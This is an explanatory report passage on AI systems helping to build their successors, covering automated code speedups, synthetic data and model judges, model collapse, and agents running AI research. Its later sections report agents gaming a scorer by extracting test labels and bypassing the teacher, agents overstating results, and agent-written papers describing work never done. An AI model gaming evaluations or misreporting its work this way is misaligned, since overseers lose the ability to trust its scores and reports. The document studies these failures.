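Anthropic warns readers not to anchor on the multiple, which depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves and does not translate into a real-world training speedup. AlphaEvolve's 23% came from a routine that mattered a great deal to Google, which had presumably made the easy savings long before. A starting program that wastes most of its time can be sped up 52x even if a company's main training code offers no comparable gain. The speedup for AI research as a whole inside Anthropic is much lower. The evaluation group METR estimated it in November 2026 at about 1.9x, potentially up to 3x, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's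 *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

The comparisons on the same starting code are safer to rely on. In them, Claude went within a year from slightly below what a skilled person achieves in a working day to far above it. The person might well get past a 4x speedup given a week, so the test doesn't establish a ceiling for people. But a leader with a well-defined piece of code to speed up now has little reason to give it to a person first.

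### Signs that the handover is going wrong

One warning sign is a gain that shrinks when the test changes. The best agent of the Darwin Gödel Machine scored 38.0% on the 50 Polyglot tasks that guided its development, but 30.7% on the full benchmark. Some of that drop is expected, because the top scorer among dozens of agents on a short test has usually had some luck.

The results were more lopsided when each agent was tested on the other's benchmark. The agent that had developed on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, almost as much as the one that had developed there. The agent that had developed on Polyglot scored only 24.5% on SWE-bench, compared with 20.0% for the starting agent and 50.0% for the one that had developed on SWE-bench. Zhang and colleagues take both results as evidence of general skill, but the second is weak evidence. Polyglot exercises mostly involve writing one file from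 scratch, and an agent can become good at them without learning much about repairing a large codebase.

A leader can check for this by holding back a test that isn't used to choose versions, preferably a different kind of test. The hyperagents experiment did this with the robot. During development, the agents wrote reward functions for walking forward. In the final test, they had to write one that got the robot's body as high as possible, which jumping does better than anything the robot would learn from walking. The full system nearly always found rewards that led to jumping, while the hand-adapted version often found rewards that only made the robot stand up tall.

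Code can also pass every test and still be code that nobody wants to maintain. The FrontierCode 2.0 benchmark estimates whether open-source maintainers would accept a model's contribution. Clubic's *Claude Fable 5.2 et Mythos 5.2 lancés en même temps par Anthropic* (2026) reports scores of 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, 45.5% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 42.8% for GPT-6 Astra. The tasks differ from those in SWE-bench, so the gap between scores on the two benchmarks doesn't cleanly measure sloppiness. Still, maintainers would apparently reject about half of the best model's contributions on FrontierCode. In a bootstrapped chain, the next version has to work on that code, and so do the people who want to understand it.

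Human review has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic, where the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If a team produced eight times as many changes and its reviewers kept to their old pace, seven out of eight changes would have to wait or go in without a proper reading. One employee described days when everything breaks for no apparent reason, and added, "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore." An engineer who has lost track of the work can still approve a change, but the approval gives little assurance that the change is sound.

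Anthropic has responded by handing over part of the reviewing as well. An automated Claude reviewer now checks proposed changes for bugs and security flaws before they go in. When the company tested it on old changes, it found that the reviewer would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website claude.ai. That is a real gain, because very good engineers had missed those bugs. But the reviewer would still have missed about two thirds of them, and it may share some blind spots with the model that wrote the code, since both come from the same family.

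*AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (Weston and Foerster, 2025) lists correctness, safety and the difficulty of interpreting the changes among the open problems for systems that modify their own code. The difficulty varies a lot with the kind of change. Google's engineers could accept a circuit they found counterintuitive because they had strong methods for checking that it still computed the same thing. A change to how a training program selects its data can't be checked this way, because it is supposed to alter the result. A reviewer has to understand the change to know whether it is a good one.

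## Having the current version supply training data and mark answers

A model's abilities depend on the examples it learns from and on which of its answers the training rewards, so two companies could run the same training code and end up with very different models. The current version can write or filter examples for its successor, or mark the successor's answers during training. Weston and Foerster call synthetic data and model judges standard building blocks of frontier models. Genewein and colleagues think AI systems are plausibly already making or selecting better training data for the next generation.

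*Synthetic data* is training material that a model has written. *Distillation* trains one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. *Reinforcement learning* has a model try many answers, scores them, and adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. *OPD Before RL* (2026) points out that distillation eventually plateaus because the student only learns to imitate. Reinforcement learning can make a student better than its teacher, but only if the scores are right.

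### How DeepSeek built R1

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek made its reasoning model R1, in enough detail to show who or what did each job. DeepSeek started with DeepSeek-V3-Base, a network that had learned to continue text from web pages and e-books. The company did not deliberately add synthetic data at that stage, but it noticed that some of the web pages contained many answers from OpenAI's models, so even the base model had learned something from another company's systems.

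DeepSeek first trained an experimental model, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The model wrote 16 answers to each question. A program compared each final answer with the known one or, for code, ran it against tests, and then gave a reward. Each answer's weight in training was its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 are right, each right answer gets a weight of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all 16 are right, or all are wrong, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

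On AIME, an American mathematics competition, accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% without a single human example of how to reason. But R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. DeepSeek therefore went back to the base network and trained R1 in four further stages, using R1-Zero as a supplier:

| Stage | What models did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
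| A few thousand starter examples | R1-Zero wrote several solutions to each problem, and DeepSeek-V3 rewrote correct ones in a readable style | Rewrote some solutions by hand as patterns to follow, then checked the models' versions |
| First reinforcement learning | The model in training wrote answers, which programs marked | Supplied the questions and reference answers, and added a reward for keeping to one language |
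| About 800,000 training examples | The partly trained model wrote solutions; V3 marked some of them against reference answers and wrote reasoning for other tasks | Set the style and checked the reasoning that V3 had written for other tasks |
| Second reinforcement learning | A scoring model that had learned from V3's judgments marked general answers | Chose the judging instructions and set the safety guidelines |

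An even older model, DeepSeek-V2.5, helped build a checker for competitive programming problems. Many of these problems have no public tests, so V2.5 wrote programs to generate them. DeepSeek discarded any test that a correct solution failed, then kept the remaining tests that caught incorrect solutions. This is a sensible way to use a fallible model, because its tests were checked against people's old solutions, which were already known to be right or wrong.

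Models wrote most of R1's 800,000 training examples, so the human share was tiny by that count. But the mathematics questions came from exams and competitions, where people had already done the hard work of setting the problems and finding the answers.

The starter examples also hurt performance in mathematics at first. The model trained on them scored 59.0% on AIME, well below R1-Zero, although it followed instructions much better (71.7% against 46.6%). A leader who looked only at mathematics would have rejected the more readable version at this point, but later stages brought its AIME score back up to 79.8%.

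In the last stage, DeepSeek used the scoring model for only the final 400 of 1,700 training steps, because more steps risked *reward hacking*, in which a model learns to get high scores without giving better answers. Even so, R1's score on ArenaHard, a test of general answers, rose from 75.6 to 92.3 in this stage. ArenaHard uses a model as judge, and V3 had judged the training pairs with instructions in ArenaHard's format. Some of the gain may therefore come from R1 learning to write answers that this kind of judge scores highly.

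### Marking by written principles

V3's judging instructions show how a model can mark work that has no single right answer. For each pair of answers, V3 had to write its own answer first, then compare the pair for correctness, helpfulness, relevance and concision. It chose one of five verdicts, from "A is significantly better" to "B is significantly better". Model judges tend to favour an answer because of its position, so DeepSeek asked V3 four times, shuffled the order of the answers and averaged the results. It dropped pairs with close results and kept the preferred and rejected answers similar in length overall. That left 66,000 pairs for training the scoring model.

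Anthropic's Constitutional AI (2022) is a related method in which a model judges answers against a written list of principles. Many later systems use a separate *rubric*, or marking scheme, for every question. In *Autodata* (2026), one model writes a legal question and its rubric, and another marks a smaller model's answers. The judge gives each criterion a 1 only if the answer satisfies it completely, and a 0 otherwise, including in unclear cases. Some criteria describe bad behaviour, and meeting them lowers the answer's score.

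Suppose a question about a tenant's deposit has three criteria: stating the deadline for returning it (5 points), naming the right statute (3 points) and inventing a court case (minus 4). An answer that meets the first two criteria but invents a case scores 4 out of 8. The question is useful for training only if the smaller model's attempts get different scores, for the same reason that R1-Zero learned nothing from 16 identical results. *Autodata* therefore has another model judge whether each question is likely to produce different scores, and send it back if not.

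Models can also write the rubrics. *From Refuse to Richness* (2026) used GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash to write them together, after a pilot on 75 questions found that their combined points covered what a range of other models said. *Rubricon* (2026) compared two sets of machine-written rubrics by training the same small model on 1,204 medical questions with each. The model trained with the set that had been refined twice did better on 500 other questions at every point measured. Experts had written the rubrics for those 500 questions, so the comparison still relied on human judgment.

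DeepSeek later stopped using a separate scoring model. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the model being trained also marks answers against a rubric, and reinforcement learning improves its marking along with its answers. This needs only a small set of human annotations. DeepSeek trained specialist models in mathematics, coding and other fields this way, then distilled more than ten of them into one. This combined model wrote its own answers, and training moved its probabilities for each next word or word fragment towards those of the relevant specialist.

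Models that mark their own work are called *self-rewarding*. According to *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey by Chen, Wang and Qu, they are attractive because their answers and marking can improve together from round to round. The danger is that errors in the two can also reinforce each other. A model that is sure Sydney is the capital of Australia will write that and then mark it correct, and training will make it surer still. The survey cites research that found rewards tied to confidence favour a model's most confident mistakes in this way.

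It also describes an experiment in which models from three providers criticised and revised their own work for ten rounds with no outside information. The amount of real change fell by 55% over the rounds, as the models mostly reworded what they had. A single outside check in the third round led them to make real changes again. That suggests a leader can leave much of the marking to the model, as long as something independent occasionally checks the work.

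### How good the checker has to be

The quality of the training data depends heavily on the checker. Suppose the current version answers 100 questions and gets 30 right. A good checker might pass 90% of the right answers and 10% of the wrong ones. That leaves 27 right answers and 7 wrong ones, so about 79% of the data is correct. If a poor checker passes 60% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones, 18 right answers and 28 wrong ones remain, and only about 39% of the data is correct.

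| Right before checking | Right and wrong answers passed | What is left | Right among those kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 of 100 | 90% and 10% | 27 right, 7 wrong | 79% |
| 30 of 100 | 60% and 40% | 18 right, 28 wrong | 39% |
| 5 of 100 | 90% and 10% | 4.5 right, 9.5 wrong | 32% |

The poor checker raises the share of right answers in the data from 30% to 39%, but a successor trained on that data would still see more wrong answers than right ones. The last row matters more for a long chain, because it shows that the same checker may work well for one step and be too weak for the next. When the current version moves on to harder questions and gets only 5% right, the good checker produces worse data than the poor one did on easier questions.

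Running the poor checker three times and keeping only the answers that pass every time would raise the share to 59% if its errors were independent. But a model that marks the same answer three times tends to repeat its mistakes, so the real gain would be smaller.

Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, proved a sharp version of this for questions with two possible answers. Let p be the share of wrong answers, and let the checker pass a share φ of right answers and ψ of wrong ones. With unlimited data, the trained model becomes perfectly accurate if

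p < 1 / (1 + ψ/φ),

and perfectly wrong if p is above that value. The condition amounts to saying that more than half of what the checker keeps must be right. In the example p is 0.7. The good checker's limit is 0.9, so training succeeds, while the poor checker's is 0.6, so the model learns the opposite of the truth. Real training is much less abrupt. Data is limited, and on questions with many possible answers the wrong ones may differ from each other and partly cancel out.

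The same team also tested how much a checker can improve a mediocre model's results. They trained a small network to calculate eigenvalues, numbers that describe how a matrix stretches space, and counted an answer as right if it was within 1%. The network's single best guess was right 20.2% of the time. When it produced 50 candidates, accuracy was 60.4% if a perfect checker picked the best one but only 19.2% if the pick was based on the network's own confidence, so the network often produced a good answer that its confidence failed to identify.

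A stronger model isn't necessarily a better checker, so a leader has to test a checker on the job it will do. When Feng and colleagues had Llama-2 write news summaries for training, using the newer Llama-3 to select among them gave worse results than using Llama-2 itself.

### Why Go was easier than essays

*Self-play* trains a system on games against itself, or on problems that it sets itself. It suited Go because the rules gave AlphaGo Zero a perfect way to check who had won. Its opponent was also always about as strong as it was, and every game provided a winning side to learn from. A game's result doesn't show which moves won it, but over millions of games good moves appear more often on the winning side.

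Researchers have applied the idea to language models. In Absolute Zero and R-Zero, two systems that Chen and colleagues describe, the model sets problems and solves them, starting with no human tasks. This works well where a program can check the answers, as in formal theorem proving. Elsewhere, such systems tend to break down unless people control what enters the training set and tie the rewards to something outside the model. The part that sets problems can also settle on a narrow range of tasks that earn good scores.

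Essays and research plans have no final score. DeepSeek even left mathematical proofs out of R1's training questions because it was hard to determine whether they were correct. Chen and colleagues rank formal proof checkers highest, followed by tests, model judges and a model's own confidence. They observe that systems have improved most where the checker ranks highest, but present this as a pattern in the literature, not a measured law. The pattern fits the calculation above, since lower-ranked checkers are likely to let through more wrong answers.

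### Model collapse and the replies to it

Critics of synthetic data argue that successive models trained on each other's output will get worse, even if most of the output looks fine. The best-known evidence is *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), by Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues. They define *model collapse* as a process in which model-written data pollutes the next generation's training set. Later models then reflect the original data less accurately, losing rare cases first.

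The loss can happen even if the model makes no mistakes. Suppose one sentence in 1,000 mentions otters, and a model that has learned this frequency perfectly writes 1,000 sentences to train its successor. There is a 37% chance that none of them mentions otters. If none does, the successor will learn nothing about otters from them, and neither will any later model trained only on the successor's output.

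Shumailov and colleagues tested this with OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. They trained it on Wikipedia text, had it write a dataset of the same size, trained the next generation on that, and repeated the process. When they kept none of the original text, perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts real text, rose from 20 to 28. Performance fell only slightly when they mixed a random 10% of the original into each generation's training data. In one example, the ninth-generation model continued a passage about medieval church towers with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

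Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, replied that developers don't usually throw away their old data. They trained chains of small language models on simple children's stories. Error rose when each generation's stories replaced the previous data, as Shumailov and colleagues had found, but stayed level or fell when the new stories were added to all the earlier data. Having more data didn't alone explain the difference, because models trained on an equally large set of purely synthetic stories still got worse, though more slowly.

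They also proved the difference for a simple linear model. When data accumulates, the error added by generation i is proportional to 1/i². The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … stays below 1.65 however many terms are added, so the total error is bounded. When each generation's data replaces the last, every generation adds the same amount of error, so the total grows without limit.

The reply has gaps. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the "original" stories, so the experiment shows the value of keeping a fixed starting set more than the value of human writing. With images of faces, error still rose slowly when data accumulated, and details such as glasses disappeared. The language models in both sets of experiments had at most 125 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, while DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion.

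The other reply, from Feng and colleagues, is to check the data. Their models got worse when trained on unfiltered output, even in large amounts. When the data was selected, including by some imperfect methods, the models could do better than the one that had generated it. R1's 600,000 reasoning examples are a poor test of the collapse theory for the same reason. DeepSeek kept only solutions it judged correct, so the answers contained information from outside the model. Checking for correctness doesn't help with rare subjects, though, because a filter can remove a wrong sentence about otters but can't add a missing one.

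Researchers still disagree in 2026, partly because they use the word "collapse" for different things, as *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) notes. *Position* (2025) calculates that total collapse in a simple model takes a number of generations roughly proportional to the amount of data in each one. With a million samples per generation, that is roughly a million generations or more, so total collapse is not an urgent problem, but rare material can vanish much sooner. More pessimistically, *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* holds that even a very small share of synthetic data can do damage, and *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) cites earlier findings that larger models and datasets can make collapse worse.

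*When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) partly reconciles the results. In its mathematical model of a network of learners, one learner can train entirely on another's output without collapsing, provided that the other draws only on stable sources. Sources that keep drifting cause the collapse. Almost everyone accepts that a closed chain decays and that some outside information prevents or slows this. The minimum amount needed is unknown, according to Chen and colleagues, and it probably varies by subject.

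### What the leader has to choose

The easiest precaution is to keep the original human data and a record of where it came from. New web text can't fully replace it. DeepSeek found OpenAI's answers in its crawl before it had started on R1, and by V4 it was filtering out mass-produced pages to reduce the risk of collapse. Keeping a random tenth of the original data protects common material better than rare material, because a document that appears once has a one in ten chance of being included. If rare languages or unusual medical cases matter, somebody has to keep them deliberately. Expert examples can also be worth paying for. *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning* (2025) found that synthetic data helped a model that marked its own answers, but less than expert data did.

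Someone also has to write the principles, or approve ones a model has written. Weston and Foerster want people and AI to develop them together. The job is small, but changing the weight of one criterion can change the marks on hundreds of thousands of answers. Rubrics leave out whatever their writers didn't think of. A student model can also pick up its teacher's traits, even from data that looks unrelated to those traits.

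The hardest choice is when to replace the marking model. If it stays the same for too long, the successor learns its weaknesses. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) shows that, in its formal model, a chain's measured score can rise in every round while its true quality falls. To catch this, a leader can have people mark a few hundred of the successor's latest answers and compare the results with the model's marks. If the marker used to pass 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, but now passes closer to 60% and 40%, the leader should stop training or change the marker.

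A new marker may give the same answers higher marks than the old one did. This is harder to notice in DeepSeek-V4's arrangement, because the marker changes throughout training. Before concluding that a successor has improved, the leader should have the same marker grade both versions' answers to the same questions, and have people read a sample of the answers on which the old and new markers disagree.

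## Having the current version run experiments and choose research questions

A leader who has handed most of the coding and grading to the current model still has to decide what to try next. This takes experiments, because nobody can tell from a description of a training method whether it will produce a better model.

Suppose a team suspects that web pages which appear many times in its training data do harm. Somebody first has to decide that this question deserves two weeks ahead of a dozen other ideas. Then the team designs an experiment. It might train three small models on the full data and three on data without the repeats, because runs of the same program with different random starting numbers give slightly different results. The team launches the six training runs, watches them and restarts any that crash. Interpreting the result can be harder. If models trained on the cleaned data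 score 0.4 points higher on average, but runs on the same data differ by 0.5, removing the repeats may have had no effect. Finally, somebody decides what to do next, such as more runs, a bigger model or a different idea.

*Research judgment* is skill in choosing which problems to work on, which results to trust and when to give up. The team needs a lot of it to choose a question, interpret the result and decide what comes next, but very little to restart a crashed run.

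### How far the handover has gone at each stage

Companies have handed AI more of the work of running experiments than of any other stage. By October 2026, OpenAI's coding agents succeeded without help at 79% of jobs that involved monitoring a training run but only 35% of those that involved launching one, according to the November instalment of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). Across all research tasks, the success rate rose between March and October from 23% to 46% for work that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for work of four to eight hours. The Russian technology site iXBT, in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), reports OpenAI's warning that staff may have changed which tasks they delegate as the agents improved, so the March and October figures may cover different work.

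Long tasks still need a person available to step in. The September instalment of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that people intervened at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks from the previous six months.

TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports a 58% success rate on OpenAI's analysis tasks, which involve interpreting results. Agents do this best when the outcome is clear. At Anthropic, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer gave Claude access to the system and little else. Claude changed one setting at a time until it found the debugging flag responsible, then reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours instead of two or three days. Claude had to find the cause, but the effect was easy to detect because a job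 either crashes or it doesn't.

The evidence is more mixed on whether AI can design research. In March 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that AI now does in a weekend experiments that used to take him a week of coding, but that he would not let it "design the whole thing" (The Decoder, *OpenAI's chief scientist trusts AI with experiments*). The research group Epoch AI has since tested current models on its own staff's work, which includes planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, earned 65% of the available marks on average. That average also covers jobs such as graphic design, so it is only a rough guide to how well the models plan research.

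People still make most of the research choices. OpenAI sorted its agents' output by type of work and found that very little of it was high-level planning. This measure could understate planning, because a decision to drop one project and start another takes a dozen words, while the code that follows takes thousands. The company's interviews are better evidence. According to iXBT, researchers in post-training and safety said that people came up with all the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, though models helped carry them out. Some pretraining specialists had developed ideas jointly with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one said that it had suggested important ones. People at OpenAI still decide which results to pursue and whether to scale them up.

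### Nine agents and one number

An April 2026 project from Anthropic is the strongest evidence that agents can do more than run other people's experiments. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 the open AI safety problem of how to train a strong model when only a weaker one is available to supervise it. The weak model stands in for people, who may one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves.

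The team used two small open models, a teacher with half a billion parameters and a student with four billion. The task was to say which of two chatbot answers is better. The teacher labels a set of examples, making many mistakes, and the student trains on those labels. The score is the *performance gap recovered*:

PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (ceiling − teacher's accuracy)

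The ceiling is the student's accuracy when it trains on correct labels. Suppose the teacher gets 60% right and the ceiling is 80%. A student that reaches 64.6% has recovered 0.23 of the gap, and one that reaches 79.4% has recovered 0.97.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and the best recovered 0.23. The agents recovered 0.97 within five days. They worked for 800 hours in total, which cost about $18,000 in computing and model use.

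The comparison isn't quite even, because two people can't work anywhere near 800 hours in a week, and they were tuning known methods while the agents were free to invent new ones. But the agents were cheap, at $22 an hour, and they went through the whole research cycle. They proposed ideas, designed quick tests, ran them, read the logs and posted their findings to a shared forum. One of their simpler methods, which recovered 0.68 on its own, trained the student first on the half of the examples about which the teacher was most confident, then on all of them at a slower rate, so that the student learned the reliable pattern before it was trained on most of the mistakes.

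People chose the problem and how to score the results. They also gave each of the nine agents a different, deliberately vague starting direction, such as reweighting the data. People wrote almost none of the project's words, but without these directions the agents soon converged on a few similar ideas and made much less progress, although they still got nearly three times the human score. In trial runs, agents did worse when people prescribed a fixed sequence of steps, because the agents then rushed into full experiments before checking the assumption behind an idea.

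Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) concludes that if agents can test ideas with little enough time and compute, running many tests may make up for poor "research taste", the industry's phrase for a sense of which ideas will work. That seems right for this project, where each training run took less than two hours, but it would be poor advice for a question that only a month-long run on thousands of chips can answer.

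### Where the winning methods stopped working

The agents had developed their methods on chat data, so the team tried the best two on mathematics and coding. The top method recovered 0.94 of the gap in mathematics and 0.47 in coding, which was still twice the human result. The second-best method recovered 0.75 in mathematics but made coding performance worse. It relied on what the student could already do without training, and the student was much weaker at coding.

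Wen and colleagues then tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. The gain was half a point, which was within the noise. They suspect their way of drawing out the model's preferences was too simple, and they tested only one idea, so the result doesn't prove that such methods fail at scale. But this method would have to work at that scale to help a company build a better successor.

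The agents also cheated. One noticed that the most common answer to each mathematics problem was usually right and told the student to choose it, ignoring the teacher. Some ran the code they were supposed to judge to see whether it worked. Others changed a single answer, resubmitted the set and worked out the correct label from whether the score rose. The researchers had worked hard to make the tests difficult to game, but none of them had predicted these tricks. Anthropic says it caught and disqualified the entries. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was extremely tight, at about ten over hundreds of hours.

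### A weaker model repairs a stronger one

In August 2026, Anthropic reported a follow-up that came closer to a real case of a model helping to build its successor. Claude had to find training methods that reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and flattery. Its methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score, depending on the behaviour, and kept working on models up to 4.7 times larger than the ones Claude had practised on.

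For the production test, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early copy of the more capable Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. In 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions and closed 65% of the gap, while the released Opus 4.8 closed 72%. Sonnet 5's best recipe used just over 2,000 training examples. Anthropic did not test whether the improvement would persist through heavy reinforcement learning on other tasks, which a leader would want to know before relying on it.

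Claude also outscored 28 human safety researchers. On deception, it closed 85% of the gap on average, while six researchers' proposals averaged 20%. However, the researchers had at most eight hours and could not test and revise their proposals, whereas Claude made more than 150 attempts in one run. Its best method was only 20% better than the best human proposal, so much of its advantage may come from being able to test and revise its methods.

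Most of Claude's ideas weren't new. On reducing flattery, 98% of its proposed methods used one published technique, training the model on its own answers that avoided flattery. Claude contributed better ways of producing those answers. Prime Intellect, a company that develops AI training tools, found the same in a contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The AI agents had no internet access, and some were far better than others at choosing experiments and interpreting noisy results. Yet every winning technique resembled something already in the literature.

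### A method the models had never seen

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test that Epoch AI built to find out whether models can go beyond the literature. The researchers took a recent training method that the models had never seen, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. They then asked agents to invent their own method that would improve a model as much as this one does.

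GPT-5.6 Sol made the best attempt, which achieved 15% of the human method's gain despite experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of chip time. If the human method raised a score from 40 to 60, this attempt would have raised it to 43. Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and the agents overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method, so their results are weak evidence of whether models can invent such a method.

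This test had a numerical score, as Anthropic's April project did, so a score alone doesn't guarantee success. But the two tests compared agents with very different human work. In April, it was one week of tuning old methods. Epoch AI chose a method that had succeeded well enough to be worth copying, and nobody counted the human ideas that had failed. Most human researchers, given the same budget and a few days, would probably fall short of that method too. The result shows that the agents couldn't produce a strong new method on demand, which is a higher bar than doing an ordinary researcher's job.

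### When the people who know the question do the grading

Many research questions have no score. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on such questions by giving them the central questions of two good papers and asking the papers' authors to grade the results. The agents couldn't look up the answers because the papers were unpublished, and the graders had spent months on the same problems.

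One question was about the personas language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect that tabular data has drifted from the data a prediction model was trained on. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model use, additional money for chips, and open access to the web.

The team rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents could do the engineering. Without help, they reviewed the literature, repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments, which most of the team's colleagues had not expected. Their opening hypotheses also resembled the ones the human researchers had started with. But they explored and tested their ideas poorly. The agent on the persona question had set aside 42 hours for exploring but settled on one approach after five. Both agents tested promising ideas on small or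 artificial datasets, saw no effect and gave up on them. Neither spent even half of its budget for model use.

Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper on drifting data, objected that the agent had tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal could. The agent's own AI reviewer had made almost the same objection. The reviewer never recommended acceptance in any round, and the agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats instead of going back to a better idea. They may have failed to act on the most important criticism because the serious faults were listed among many minor ones.

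Two papers are a tiny sample. The graders also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. But a rerun of one question with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software produced nearly all the same failures. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results. The agents gave up attractive claims when the evidence contradicted them, and one ran a test that overturned its own main finding.

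Other agents have reported their work less accurately. In *Into the Unknown* (2026), scientists at US national laboratories supplied 15 unpublished ideas for follow-up studies in fields such as plasma physics and quantum computing, along with conditions a good paper would have to meet. Nine agents wrote 135 papers. None met all the conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they described work the agent had never done or gave numbers that contradicted its records.

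### The paper that passed peer review

*Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature*, describes the AI Scientist, a system from the Japanese company Sakana AI and several universities that goes through all the stages by itself. The system proposes ideas within a field that people choose, drops those too close to published work, writes and runs the code, writes the paper and reviews it.

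The team submitted three of its papers to a workshop at a leading machine learning conference in 2025. The reviewers knew that some submissions came from AI, but not which ones. One paper scored 6, 7 and 6, enough for acceptance, and the team withdrew it as planned.

It was a first, but the bar was fairly low. The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, so two of three ordinary papers would typically have been accepted. The team judged that none of its three papers was good enough for the main conference, which accepted 32%. People had also picked the most promising outputs at every stage. Lu and colleagues point out that without this filtering the system would still have produced the same papers, but along with others and at a higher total cost. That is true, but people still supplied part of the research judgment by picking out the good ones.

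The system's automated reviewer could in principle take over that job. On papers from 2025, it matched human reviewers on balanced accuracy, at 66%, but it was more lenient. It rejected 17% of the papers that the conference had accepted and passed 52% of those that the conference had rejected. Human reviewers in an earlier experiment rejected 52% of the accepted papers and passed 17% of the rejected ones. If a conference accepted 32 of 100 submissions, the automated reviewer would pass about 27 of those 32 and 35 of the other 68. A leader who funded everything it passed would spend more than half of the money on papers that the conference had turned down.

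Conference decisions are themselves an unreliable standard. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which two committees reviewed the same papers, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again.

### 129 wrong turns

All of these studies score whole projects, which makes it hard to separate poor judgment from poor execution. Anthropic tried to measure judgment alone. It reviewed sessions from early 2026 in which its researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as why a model scored badly on a benchmark, and found 129 in which the researcher at some point took an unhelpful direction. It showed various models only the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session ended, decided whether the model's step or the researcher's was better.

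Claude Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, won 51% of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. Anthropic then repeated the test on 127 moments when the researcher's move had been strong, and the models won only about 20% of the time.

Anthropic picked moments at which the researchers were wrong, so the 64% does not mean that the model has better judgment than they do. How the model would do over a whole working day depends on how often researchers make weak decisions. If 80% of their decisions were strong, a model that beat 64% of the weak ones and 20% of the strong ones would beat about 29% overall. At those rates, it would beat more than half only if more than two thirds of the researchers' decisions were weak.

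Hindsight probably raised the 64% figure and lowered the 20% figure, so the true gap may be smaller. When the researcher had taken a wrong turn, the judge knew it had led nowhere, but nobody had tried the model's suggestion, so it had no chance to fail. At the strong moments, the researcher had the advantage because the judge had seen their move succeed. The low second figure does show that the judge wasn't simply favouring answers from models.

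The rise from 51% to 64% is more useful, since both models were tested on the same moments and scored by the same kind of judge. With only 129 moments, chance could easily move either figure by about four points, but the improvement is probably real. The test concerns the next step in an investigation that somebody else had started, which is a much smaller decision than choosing what to investigate.

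### Why the results differ

| Study | What the agents had to do | What they had to beat or satisfy | Who or what judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | Raise one score | A week of tuning known methods | A program |
| Owen and Bye | Invent a training method | A successful method they had not seen | Measured improvement |
| Kirgis and colleagues | Answer an open question | The standard of a top conference | Authors who had studied it for months |
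| Lu and colleagues | Find a topic and write a paper | The standard of a workshop | Blind reviewers |
| Anthropic | Suggest the next step | One move by a researcher | A model that knew the outcome |

A fixed score helps at nearly every stage. With one, an agent can see whether an idea worked, so it needs less judgment to interpret the result and can recover from a bad choice by trying something else. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, the agents had no signal that they had dropped a good idea too early, and they failed to work it out from the evidence.

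How well agents do also depends on whether a suitable method already exists. Agents that can combine published techniques and tune them through hundreds of small trials now beat people who have less time. They have done much worse when the method is missing from the literature, even with a score to guide them.

The evaluation also depends on who or what judges the work. A scoring program gives credit for a higher number however the agent got it, even by extracting the test labels. Authors who know a question well will notice when a paper hasn't answered it, but they need days to read each paper, so Kirgis and colleagues could study only two. Blind reviewers are between these extremes, since they spend a few hours on each paper and know less about the subject than those authors do.

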